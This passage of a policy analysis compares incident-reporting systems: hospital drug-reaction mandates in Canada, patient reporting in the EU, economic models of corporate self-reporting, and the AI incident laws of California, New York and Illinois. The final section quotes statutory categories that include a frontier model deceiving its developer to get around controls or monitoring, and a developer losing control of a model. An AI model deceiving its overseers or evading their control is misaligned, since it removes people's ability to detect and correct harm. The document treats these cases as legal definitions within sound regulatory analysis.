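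Southwest reported its violation within a day of finding it, which would have counted as a success in a tally of disclosures. The failure came afterwards, when the person who received the report did not insist on a repair. Sending company disclosures to an independent body such as NASA would have removed the close relationship, but NASA has no power over airlines and could not have grounded the aircraft. A disclosure scheme for companies needs a regulator that can order them to fix the problem, and someone outside the relationship who checks that the regulator does so.

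### Legal protection for hospital reports

Reports are harder to protect in hospitals than in aviation. Reynard noted that most aviation incidents harm nobody, so nobody has a legal claim, whereas an adverse event in a hospital has injured somebody who might sue. The FAA can promise not to fine a pilot, but a hospital regulator cannot promise that a patient will not sue, so keeping a report out of a lawsuit requires a change in the law.

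The Institute of Medicine's patient-safety report *To Err Is Human* (2000) described litigation as a substantial deterrent to reporting. Congress spent several years on bills to address this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Care Quality*, the Senate health committee approved a bill in March 2005 to encourage voluntary reporting by giving legal protection to data and reports on medical errors. It became the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act later that year.

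There is little evidence that the Act made hospital staff report much more. The inspector general's 2012 report found that staff reported only 14 percent of harm events three years after the Act passed. There is no comparable figure from before the Act, so it may have improved reporting modestly or not at all. But administrators attributed most of the missing reports to staff not seeing the events as reportable, which a promise of confidentiality would not have changed.

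A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, by contrast, usually knows it was a mistake and mainly has to decide whether it is safe to admit it. Legal protection is likely to increase reporting most where people already recognise what they should report but are afraid to do so.

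## Legal duties and penalties: before-and-after evidence

A promise of protection does little when staff don't recognise an event as reportable, so governments have also tried making reporting compulsory. They can place the duty on doctors and nurses, on the hospital that employs them or on the company that makes the product. Most of the evidence concerns medicines. Canada is the clearest case because its hospitals' duty to report began on a known date and the regulator had already been counting their voluntary reports for years.

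### Canada's duty on hospitals

Vanessa's Law, passed in 2014, is named after Vanessa Young, whose death in 2000 exposed gaps in Canada's drug-safety rules. It gave the government power to make health institutions report serious drug reactions. *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2019) set out the detailed rules, which took effect on 16 December 2019. Canada had run a voluntary reporting scheme since 1965 and tried easier forms, teaching and publicity, but reporting stayed low. The government cited international estimates that as few as 1 to 10 percent of reactions reach a company or regulator, and saw no evidence that Canada did better.

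A hospital must now report a serious reaction within 30 days of first documenting it. A reaction is serious if it puts a patient in hospital, prolongs a hospital stay, threatens life, or causes lasting disability, a birth defect, or death. The hospital does not have to establish that the drug caused the reaction. Officials considered limiting the duty to reactions missing from the drug's label, but they thought this would screen out useful reports and make the rule harder to follow.

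The duty covers only documented reactions. The rules do not require hospitals to look for reactions or record them, and they exempt hospitals that lack certain details the regulator needs for a basic assessment. RAPS (2015), a professional body for regulatory staff, noted that most reactions go undocumented, citing a commentary by Corinne Hohl, an emergency doctor in Vancouver. A hospital that keeps poorer records therefore has less to report. Arnold and Llerena identified a similar weakness in AI incident reporting.

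### What happened to the number of reports

Hospitals sent the regulator 869 reports of serious reactions in 2015, 716 in 2018, 850 in 2019, 4,970 in 2020, 4,573 in 2021 and 3,884 in 2022, according to Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program* (2024). Reports had been drifting down before the duty to report began and then rose almost sixfold in a year, so the law must have caused most of the increase.

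The increase also lasted longer than the gains from most training. In 2022 hospitals were still sending 4.6 times as many reports as in 2019, whereas most of the effect of the Portuguese workshops had faded within sixteen months. Hospitals can keep using a procedure they set up to comply with a law even after staff have forgotten their training. By July 2023 hospitals had sent 16,520 reports since the law took effect, including 678 deaths. If that total uses the same definitions as the yearly counts, hospitals sent roughly 3,000 reports in the first half of 2023, and the decline had stopped.

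Health Canada also gives the hospitals' share of all reports, which rose from 1.3 percent in 2019 to 9 percent in 2020 and fell to 6.5 percent in 2022. The rise in 2020 slightly overstates the improvement because reports from other sources fell that year. The 850 hospital reports in 2019 were 1.3 percent of the total, so the total was about 65,000 (850 ÷ 0.013). The same calculation gives about 55,000 for 2020. Had the total stayed at 65,000, the hospitals' share in 2020 would have been 7.6 percent.

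The regulator therefore received fewer reports in total in the first year of the mandate than in the year before. Some hospital reports may also have replaced reports that used to come through manufacturers, since before 2019 a hospital could tell the manufacturer about a reaction and the manufacturer then had to tell Health Canada. Nobody has worked out how many of the new hospital reports described reactions that the regulator would otherwise have missed.

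The pandemic began about three months after the duty took effect, which complicates the comparison. Health Canada says the pandemic interfered with efforts to help hospitals build up their reporting, so the count might have risen further in normal years. The pandemic had a more visible effect on reports about medical devices, which hospitals have had to send since the same date. Health Canada's *Serious adverse drug reactions and medical device incidents reported by Canadian hospitals* (2023) attributes spikes in April and May 2020 to reports about protective equipment, which should not affect the counts of drug reactions.

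A few hospitals did much of the reporting. The evaluation gives these examples for 2020 to 2022:

| Hospital group | Hospitals | Reports | Reports per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| University Health Network, Toronto | 4 | 38 | 10 |
| Hamilton Health Sciences | 7 | 313 | 45 |
| CHU de Québec-Laval University | 5 | 1,713 | 343 |
| Vancouver General Hospital | 1 | 1,149 | 1,149 |

The last two groups, which have six hospitals in total, sent 21 percent of the national total for those years. The Toronto group runs some of the country's largest hospitals, and its patients cannot have been so much safer, so the gap must reflect how each hospital finds and files reports.

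### How many reactions hospitals still leave out

Adverse drug events lead to more than 700,000 hospital admissions a year in Canada, according to *Characterizing and Comparing Adverse Drug Events Documented in 2 Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Lau, Cragg and colleagues, 2024). A reaction that puts somebody in hospital is serious by definition. The 4,970 reports made in 2020 would cover 0.7 percent of those admissions, up from about 0.12 percent in 2019. Some of the admissions would not count as reactions under the rules, such as those of patients who fell ill after not taking a medicine. Even if only half of them counted, hospitals would have reported 1.4 percent.

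This share is a rough estimate because it compares a national estimate with a count of reports and does not trace any patient. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* did trace patients, at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec City. Trained reviewers read the records of 500 patients picked at random, 125 from each year from 2018 to 2021, and found 302 serious events, 17 of them deaths. None of the records showed a report to Health Canada, before or after the duty began.

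The study concluded that the law had made little difference, but its sample was too small to show this. The same researchers later found that staff had entered 76 serious reactions in the hospital's own registry between 16 December 2019 and the end of 2021. The hospital admits about 16,000 patients a year, or about 32,000 over that period. At that rate, a sample of 250 patients would contain 0.6 of a report on average, and more often than not none. Reporting could have risen several-fold without showing up in the sample.

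The registry is more useful as a rough measure of underreporting. The reviewers found 162 serious events among the 250 patients from 2020 and 2021, which implies about 20,700 among all patients admitted in those years. The 76 reports would be 0.4 percent of those events. This figure is too low because the reviewers followed Health Canada's broad definition and counted any undesirable medical event in a patient taking medicines unless something else had clearly caused it. Patients at a heart hospital often get worse for reasons unrelated to their drugs. If only one in ten of the events was a drug reaction, staff would have reported about 4 percent of the reactions, which is still well short of what the law requires.

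The government's cost forecast suggests that it expected far more reports. It estimated that hospitals would spend CAD 515 million over ten years in present value, or about CAD 73 million a year if spread evenly at its 7 percent discount rate. Hospitals filed some 21,000 reports on drugs and devices in the first three and a half years, or about 6,000 a year. At the forecast spending, that comes to about CAD 12,000 per report. No reaction form takes that much work, so officials must have either expected many more reports or greatly overestimated what hospitals would spend.

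### The same duty with an easier form

Part of the difference between hospitals probably comes from their software. Hospitals in British Columbia can comply with the law using either of two reporting systems, which Lau and colleagues compared between December 2019 and December 2022. The older system is a web form with 26 compulsory fields. Its reports go to safety officers and then to Health Canada, and the clinicians treating the patient never see them.

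The newer system, ActionADE, has five compulsory fields and fills in the patient's details and recent prescriptions automatically. When a clinician records a reaction, the record goes into the province's drug database, and a community pharmacist who later tries to dispense the same drug gets an alert. About a third of the adverse drug events that emergency departments see are repeats of earlier ones, so these alerts can prevent harm. The system sends the report to Health Canada as a by-product.

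At sites where staff could choose either system, they recorded four to six times as many comparable reactions in ActionADE as in the older form. The legal duty was the same for both. The comparison was not randomised, and several things besides the form differed, including that staff were encouraged to use ActionADE as part of a research project. Lau and colleagues also belong to the team that built ActionADE. Pharmacists wrote 92 percent of the ActionADE reports, so its success may depend on having pharmacists on the wards with time to record reactions.

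The form also influenced which drugs the regulator heard about. In the older system, 41 percent of reports concerned iohexol, a dye that hospitals inject before scans, and imaging staff filed nearly half of all reports. Reactions to a dye usually happen within minutes, in front of the person who injected it. In ActionADE, reports most often concerned blood-pressure medicines and blood thinners, which cause harm slowly and often at home.

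ActionADE may also explain Vancouver General's high count, since the hospital was the first to use it. But the two systems together held only 884 serious events for the whole health authority over the same period, fewer than the 1,149 that Health Canada attributes to this hospital alone. Some of the reports in the national count therefore probably describe reactions that were not serious, which ActionADE also sends.

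Hohl, a co-author of the comparison, has refused to file reports with Health Canada directly. Hohl told Stewart (2021), in *B.C. researchers testing software solution to chronic under-reporting of dangerous drug events*, that the information "disappears in a black box". Mikael Hoffmann, a Swedish physician, similarly thinks efforts to raise reporting fail because they ignore what clinicians care about most, the patient in front of them. In Drug Safety Matters' *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, Hoffmann favors improving how health records document reactions instead. Both have a stake in the remedy they propose, but the British Columbia figures support them.

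### Encouragement without penalties

A September 2023 news analysis, summarised in NBHC's *Analysis finds nearly 50% of hospitals across Canada failed to report* (2023), found that nearly half of Canada's hospitals failed to report. The government had extended the duty beyond acute care to every licensed hospital, so some of these may be small or long-stay hospitals that see few serious reactions. That could not explain why the four Toronto hospitals filed only 38 reports.

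Health Canada responded with persuasion, according to its evaluation. By August 2023, officials had held four national webinars and 348 regional outreach activities, sent nine newsletter updates and answered more than 1,500 queries. They concluded that the effect was unclear because reports had not risen after the initial jump. Health-care groups asked for more education. The evaluation's account of the mandate mentions no fine or prosecution of a hospital.

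In November 2023 a member of parliament asked what Health Canada had done to make hospitals comply, and whether it had published each hospital's reports so that doctors and patients could see which hospitals were breaking the law (openparliament.ca, 2023). Publishing the counts would cost little, but a bare list would be unfair to hospitals with few patients, and readers would need to treat a low count as the warning sign.

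Hospitals might also see little reason to comply if their reports rarely led to anything. Health Canada makes about 15 safety recommendations a year, such as a change to a drug's label. Its database of reports was the main source for 10 percent of them, and hospital reports were the main source for 0.5 percent, or about one recommendation every 13 years. That last figure understates the value of hospital reports, since they can also confirm a suspicion that first arose elsewhere.

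Under Canada's duty to report, which had almost no threat of penalty behind it, hospitals that were willing and had a good procedure reported much more, but many others seem to have carried on as before. The Canadian evidence cannot show how those other hospitals would have responded to a credible fine.

### Duties on doctors and nurses

The best comparison of national reporting duties comes from ICMRA's *Increasing Adverse Event Reporting (IAER) subproject* (2018), a survey by an international coalition of medicines regulators. Ten national regulators answered its questions about who must report. Sweden, Japan, Singapore and Mexico required professionals to report, and Sweden, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and China required institutions to.

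Two-thirds of the regulators that rated the duty on professionals called its effect neutral, and the rest called it positive. For institutions the split was 60 to 40. None called the effect negative. With so few countries, each percentage stands for only one to three regulators, and their explanations are more informative than the scores:

- Sweden had made no formal assessment.
- Japan had seen no effect on the number of reports.
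- Singapore did not really enforce the duty, because it preferred to work with doctors, and so thought the duty had made no real difference.
- Brazil had noticed more reports from hospitals.
- China thought institutions knew more about drug reactions, but underreporting was unchanged.

"Neutral" therefore covers a regulator that had looked and found no effect, one that had not looked, and one that had not tried to enforce the rule. The survey included questions about how countries enforced and audited their mandates, and no regulator described doing either. The results are fair evidence that a duty on doctors achieves little if nobody checks compliance, but they don't show what an enforced duty would achieve.

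The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Drug Safety and Health Canada* also concluded that compulsory reporting does not seem to improve reporting rates in countries that have tried it. Despite a legal duty to report, the Israeli children's division produced no reports before Kronenfeld and colleagues began their programme.

A regulator would find it difficult to enforce such a duty, because to punish a doctor for silence it would have to learn of the reaction some other way and show that the doctor had noticed it and suspected the drug. A hospital, by contrast, has records that an inspector can read and managers who can assign somebody to report reactions. Some Canadian hospitals have trained administrative staff to search medical files for reactions and report them, so that reporting doesn't depend on a busy doctor remembering. This may be why regulators in the survey thought mandates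 on institutions had done more good than mandates on professionals, although a difference of one country could produce that result.

Japan is a partial exception. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* cites a study that found the average number of vaccine reaction reports rose from 231 to 1,227 a year after Japan changed its reporting rules. A reporting rule is easier to follow for vaccines than for most treatments because the clinician knows the date and the product, the patient is usually healthy beforehand, and a reaction soon afterwards stands out. A rise in the number of vaccinations could also account for some of the increase.

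### Duties on manufacturers

Companies that sell medicines submit most of the reports regulators hold. In 2019, industry reported 96.1 percent of the serious reactions that Health Canada recorded. The FDA has received about 2.2 million reports a year since 2018, mostly from parties required to report. A drug company needs the regulator's permission to sell its products and employs people to deal with the regulator, so it has a strong reason to report and the means to do so. In Health Canada's survey, about 95 percent of industry respondents said they could easily report reactions and other problems.

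The duty still depends on doctors telling the company about reactions. If, for example, doctors report 5 percent of the reactions to a drug and the company passes on every report, the regulator receives 5 percent, and a larger fine for late or missing reports cannot raise that figure. The 2014 law increased the maximum penalty for makers of unsafe products from CAD 5,000 to CAD 5 million, and allowed courts to go higher for intentional violations. This can stop a company from hiding what it knows, but it gives doctors no reason to report more.

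The hospital mandate was meant to fill this gap by collecting reports where patients arrive. Companies complained that Health Canada did not share reaction reports with them under the mandate, which created a smaller gap.

### Letting patients report in Europe

The European Union's 2012 reform gave patients a legal basis for reporting suspected reactions themselves. It also required governments to take appropriate measures to encourage patients and professionals to report. A patient who reports directly does not depend on a doctor to recognise the reaction or find time to fill in a form.

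*Trends in adverse drug reaction reporting in eight selected countries* (2025) followed reports from 2012 to 2022. The overall reporting rate rose significantly in every country except Belgium, by an average of 10 percent a year in Canada and 32 percent a year in Lithuania. Over ten years, those rates amount to 2.7-fold and 16-fold increases. The share of reports sent by patients grew in every country except Canada.

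The reform cannot be credited with the whole increase. Reports also rose in countries where patients could report before 2012, and in Canada, which the reform did not affect. The figures start in the year of the reform, so they include no earlier trend for comparison. Vaccines were among the most frequently reported products, and the period includes the COVID-19 vaccination campaigns, when millions of people received a new medicine and had a strong interest in its side effects.

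The ratio of serious to non-serious reports also fell in five of the eight countries, including Lithuania, where total reports grew fastest. A regulator looking for rare and dangerous reactions gains less from the growth in reports than the totals suggest, although patients notice some things that doctors don't.

### Where American hospital mandates lose events

The inspector general's 2025 study, described earlier, found that hospitals reported 5 of the 266 harm events, or 2 percent, to their state or the Medicare agency.

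Hospitals broke the reporting rules for only 10 of the missing events. They knew about another 79, but these did not meet the reporting threshold. The other 172 either were not in any hospital system, or the inspector general could not tell whether they were.

Simple arithmetic shows what each remedy could achieve, if uncaptured events resembled captured ones:

| Change | Events reported, out of 266 |
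|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Hospitals obey the law fully | 15 |
| Hospitals capture every event | about 14 |
| The law covers all harm | about 31 |
| Full capture and full obedience | about 42 |

The estimates rest on only 15 reportable events, so they are imprecise. They also assume, optimistically, that hospitals would still report a third of the events the law covers if it covered every minor injury. But they show that penalties alone would not be enough, because even if fines made every hospital obey the law, the authorities would not learn of 251 of the 266 events.

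Widening the threshold looks like the most effective single change in the table, but it is also the one most likely to overwhelm the people who read the reports. Lawmakers who want only the worst events may accept leaving out most of the 79. They have less reason to accept missing the 172, because a hospital cannot tell whether an event it never recorded was one of the worst.

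## A model of when a firm reports itself

Economists have a standard account of why an organisation might not report an event it knows it should, and what would change its decision. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) considered people who have done something harmful and can either admit it and pay a known penalty or stay silent and risk a larger one. They will admit it if the known penalty is no more than the larger one multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Someone with a 20 percent chance of a $100,000 fine would confess if the fine for confessing were $20,000 or less.

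A discount of that size does not weaken deterrence, because offenders expect to pay the same on average whether or not they confess. The authority no longer has to look for those who confess, and offenders who dislike risk can exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. The harder an offence is to detect, the larger the discount must be, and Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small. Some people also stay silent because they underestimate the penalty or do not know they broke a rule. Others do so because they know their case is unusually hard to detect.

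### The firm's choice

A firm that reports an incident may face a penalty, lawsuits, lost customers and closer supervision. Call the total cost of disclosure D. If the firm hides the incident and it is discovered anyway, the firm bears D, a fine F for hiding it, and the cost R of the extra damage to its reputation. If p is the probability that a hidden incident is discovered, hiding costs p(D + F + R) on average. The firm reports when this is more than D, that is, when p > D ÷ (D + F + R).

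The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Case | Cost of reporting | Cost if a hidden incident comes to light | Firm reports if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 20, F = 1, R = 0 | 20 | 21 | 95% |
| Fine raised to 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| Safe harbour, fine of 1 | 5 | 21 | 24% |
| Reputational loss of 80, fine of 1 | 20 | 101 | 20% |

A small fine has little effect on reporting when disclosure is expensive. The safe harbour, which cuts the cost of reporting from 20 to 5, encourages reporting far more than a tenfold increase in the fine. A legislature would have to set the fine, F, at 64 to get the same effect without the safe harbour. But the safe harbour works only if firms that hide incidents lose its protection. If it covered them too, exposure would cost 6 instead of 21, and the firm would report only if the chance of exposure, p, were above 83 percent.

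Each feature of a reporting law changes one or more of these quantities. Confidentiality and protection from lawsuits lower D, while a public register of reports raises it. Penalties for late or missing reports set F. Naming companies that hid incidents raises R. Inspections, whistleblower protections and outside access to company logs raise p.

The fine applies only to incidents that meet the reporting threshold. For other incidents, F is zero, and R may be zero too if the public does not see silence as a cover-up. The firm would then report only if pD were greater than D, which is impossible. A firm that cared only about money would never volunteer such an incident unless it gained something by doing so.

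A larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection, but the fine needed rises quickly as that chance falls. With D at 20 and no reputational loss, F must be above 20 when p is 50 percent and above 180 when p is 10 percent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar inequality to India's data-protection law, with illustrative figures. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while a company that suffers a breach and gets caught loses 3.5 billion in fines and reputation. Compliance therefore pays whenever the yearly chance of being breached and caught is above 2.9 percent. The book concludes that with penalties this large, compliance depends on the regulator's capacity to detect violations.

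### Why a firm might not look

The model so far assumes that the firm knows about the incident. Many reporting duties, such as Canada's duty on hospitals, begin only when an organisation discovers or documents an event, so a firm that has discovered nothing has broken no reporting rule under such a duty.

Suppose that D is 20 and that an incident has a 30 percent chance of coming to light whether or not the firm finds it first. If the firm does not look, it expects to lose 6 (0.3 × 20), with no fine. If it looks and finds the incident when the fine F is 1, it can hide the incident at an expected loss of 6.3, so finding it adds only 0.3 to the expected loss. If F is 100, hiding the incident would bring an expected loss of 36, so the firm would report it and lose 20. The firm would then look only if finding the incident early saved it more than 14 plus the cost of the search, for instance by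 limiting the damage. The larger fine therefore makes the firm report incidents it knows about, but also gives it a strong reason not to look for them.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, found the same problem in the rule that makes companies liable for their employees' crimes. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and each offence has a one in five chance of being detected, so the firm expects one fine. Monitoring deters two of the five, but the evidence it produces raises the chance of detection to one in two, so the firm now expects 1.5 fines. Monitoring therefore adds $0.5 million to the firm's expected fines if each fine is $1 million, and $5 million if each is $10 million, so raising the fine makes monitoring less attractive.

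The result depends on how many offences monitoring prevents. If monitoring had deterred four of the five employees, the firm would expect only half a fine, and a large enough fine would make monitoring worthwhile. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* adds that very harsh penalties can discourage monitoring. If a single conviction would ruin a firm, it gains little from monitoring that reduces misconduct without eliminating it.

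A firm that looks for its own violations makes detection more likely, because looking leaves evidence. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) gives the example of the Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed emissions from its brewery in Golden, Colorado. Coors found that beer spilled during brewing was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol, and it disclosed the results. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have discovered on its own.

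### Rewarding firms that look

Arlen and Kraakman considered making a firm liable only if it failed to monitor properly. In their example, a fine of twice the cost of monitoring would be enough to make firms monitor, because a firm that did not would expect to pay one fine, while a firm that did would pay only for the monitoring. But courts would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, and firms that met the standard would pay nothing for the harm their employees still caused. They therefore preferred a combined rule, with high penalties for every firm and large reductions for those that monitor, investigate and report.

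Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested a higher fine for firms that did not investigate, set so that investigating would not change what a firm expects to pay. Suppose that a violation does $3 million of harm, and that the regulator detects it 30 percent of the time if the firm has investigated and 15 percent of the time if it has not. With a fine of $10 million for a firm that investigated and $20 million for one that did not, either firm would expect to pay $3 million.

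A regulator usually cannot see whether a firm investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed three substitutes. One is to base the fine on how the regulator found the violation. Suppose that revealing internal documents turn up in 70 percent of detected cases when the firm investigated, and in 20 percent when it did not. For the same $3 million of harm, the regulator could charge $4 million when it finds such documents and $24 million when it does not. A firm would again expect to pay $3 million whether or not it investigated. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the expected fines come to $3 million only if it is one and a third times the harm.) The rule is counterintuitive because incriminating documents would reduce the fine.

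The second substitute is disclosure, because a firm that has not investigated has nothing to disclose. The regulator could charge $3 million for a disclosed violation and $20 million for one it found itself. A firm that investigated would then disclose, because it would expect to pay $6 million (0.3 × 20) if it kept quiet. A firm that never investigated would expect to pay $3 million (0.15 × 20), the same as for a disclosed violation, so it would save nothing by not investigating. The $20 million fine deters firms only if the regulator can still find violations itself. Firms may also disclose their smaller violations to draw attention away from the worse ones.

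Finally, the regulator could add a penalty whenever it finds a problem that the firm would have fixed had it known. This punishes ignorance directly, but the regulator must know roughly what the repair would have cost.

The same reasoning applies to a duty to report incidents. A law could require companies to search for incidents, or penalise them for missing any that a reasonable search would have found. Either would reduce the incentive to stay ignorant, though somebody would have to define a reasonable search.

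### What American firms disclosed

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy of 1995 provides a partial test of the model. Under the policy, a firm that finds a violation through regular audits, reports it promptly and corrects it avoids the punitive part of the fine, but still pays the part that recovers what it saved by breaking the rule. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA regularly cited such totals as evidence of success.

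Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the violations these firms disclosed, but only 17 percent of those the EPA detected through ordinary enforcement. The average fine for a disclosed violation, before any discount, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in cases the EPA heard itself and $527,236 in cases it took to federal court. In one EPA newsletter, 511 of the 600 violations described were apparently failures by the telephone company GTE to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

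A version of the inequality can explain this pattern. Disclosure removes only the punitive share of the fine, so it is worthwhile when that share is greater than the chance of escaping detection, whatever the size of the fine. In GTE's case the punitive share was 98 percent, so disclosure was worthwhile if the EPA had more than a 2 percent chance of finding the violation. A firm that had saved a lot by leaving out pollution controls might have a punitive share of, say, 30 percent, and would gain from disclosing only if the chance of detection were above 70 percent.

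The EPA rarely published the two parts of a fine separately, so Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation properly. They also suspected that some firms were disclosing minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones. The policy probably contributed too, because it excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. Whatever the reason, the number of disclosures was a poor measure of whether the EPA was learning about the pollution it most wanted to stop.

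Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier version of the paper, however, they found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with worse histories. A regulator that relaxes its scrutiny of every firm that reports itself would therefore be too lenient with those that have worse histories.

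A safe harbour can do harm if it is too broad. Guerrero and Innes studied American industries from 1989 to 2003, when many states were passing laws to protect firms that audited themselves. Limited immunity and laws that kept audit documents out of court tended to reduce pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it because firms had less reason to prevent violations. The inequality doesn't capture this effect because it applies only after an incident has happened.

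Criminal law has tried smaller discounts. Since 1991, US sentencing guidelines have reduced fines for companies that run compliance programmes, report crimes and cooperate. In *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, Arlen (2012) argued that the reductions were too small to outweigh the greater chance of punishment these steps bring, especially for large firms whose managers were involved. Crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which suggests that detection had not improved. On average only one convicted company a year had reported itself, but this figure understates self-reporting, because prosecutors have increasingly chosen not to charge companies that confess and cooperate, so most of them probably never reach sentencing.

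### What the model leaves out

The model treats the firm as a single person who knows p. In practice, p depends on how many people know about the incident and what they stand to gain by talking. An incident that only a few loyal employees know about is much easier to hide. Some American laws pay informants, which raises p at little cost to the regulator. Members of a cartel face a similar risk, because each knows that another may confess first in return for leniency. According to Angelucci and Han, schemes that reward companies for reporting often protect the employees involved as well, but schemes for employees to report their own misconduct are rare.

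Managers decide whether to report, and their interests can differ from the company's. The firm in the last row of the table should report if p is above 20 percent. Suppose a hidden incident has a 30 percent chance of coming to light eventually, but only a 10 percent chance before the chief executive leaves. The company would do better to report, but a chief executive who ignored whatever happened after leaving would hide the incident. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that publicly traded companies are more likely to commit crimes when their managers own a smaller share of the business.

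People also report because they think they should. Doctors usually gain nothing by reporting a drug reaction and face no penalty for staying silent. The model therefore predicts that they would never report, but some do. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022) argues that law deters partly by expressing social condemnation, which changes what people consider acceptable. A legal duty to report may therefore have some effect even where the expected fine is tiny. The effect is probably weaker if nobody checks, since Arlen and Kornhauser also think that governments must detect misconduct reliably for either norms or sanctions to work. Research described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* similarly found that firms kept their promises to police themselves more because regulators were watching than because regulators threatened them.

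## What the AI incident reporting laws require

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share most of their definitions almost word for word, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the states coordinated them. In March 2026 New York's governor signed an amendment that brought the state's law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

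### Which incidents count

In each state the duty falls on companies that have trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later rounds of training. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts any of the following as a critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
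- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

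Companies therefore have to report most kinds of failure only after somebody has been hurt. SB 53 would not require a report if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was injured. It also would not require one if a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

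Only the deception category excludes events during testing, and the exclusion is fairly narrow. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning a test of whether the model will deceive its developer. Deception during an ordinary coding test could still be reportable, but the company would have to judge whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 gives no method for deciding that. The other categories cover injuries during tests, but tests rarely injure anyone, so the harm requirement keeps most testing incidents out of the system. OpenAI's July incident, which a California official said fell below the threshold, happened during testing.

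New York and Illinois use the same four categories as California, so an event that falls below California's threshold falls below theirs too. SB 53 requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The review covers the definitions that determine which models and companies the law applies to, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to let companies write their own safety plans, but a weaker defence of the incident definition, which is a detailed rule with fixed numbers.

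### Deadlines and contents

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. New York also allows 72 hours, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives two starting points: when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it has grounds to reasonably believe that one has.

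These differences could move a deadline by weeks. Suppose a model injures somebody on 1 March. On 1 April an engineer finds logs that strongly suggest the model was responsible, and on 1 May the company's investigation confirms it. In Illinois the report is due on 4 April. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 1 May, which would make the report due on 16 May. In New York the deadline is probably 4 April, but a company might argue for 4 May. None of the deadlines is counted from the injury itself, so no deadline applies to a company that never checks its logs.

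All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The reports can be short. California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company may send a fuller account later. The office must review the report, but SB 53 does not give it power to demand logs or answers to follow-up questions. NASA's analysts can't compel pilots to answer either, but pilots who report to ASRS risk less by answering than AI companies do.

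The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident, so New York could require more without passing another law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, describes that law as a way of producing evidence for later policy, but concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

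### Confidentiality without immunity

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but the enforcer of a state AI law can read the report and knows who sent it, unlike the FAA under ASRS.

In Illinois, companies must send every report to the state's emergency agency and to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them for breaking the law. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general. In California, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

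None of the laws offers immunity, and none bars prosecutors or plaintiffs from using a report as evidence. The laws penalise a company for failing to report, publishing misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own safety framework, but not for the incident itself. A report could reveal one of these violations. It could also help somebody sue the company under other laws, and the AI laws do not limit such suits. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits only for violations of the AI laws themselves.

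### Penalties

In California, the penalty for failing to report depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's figures are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

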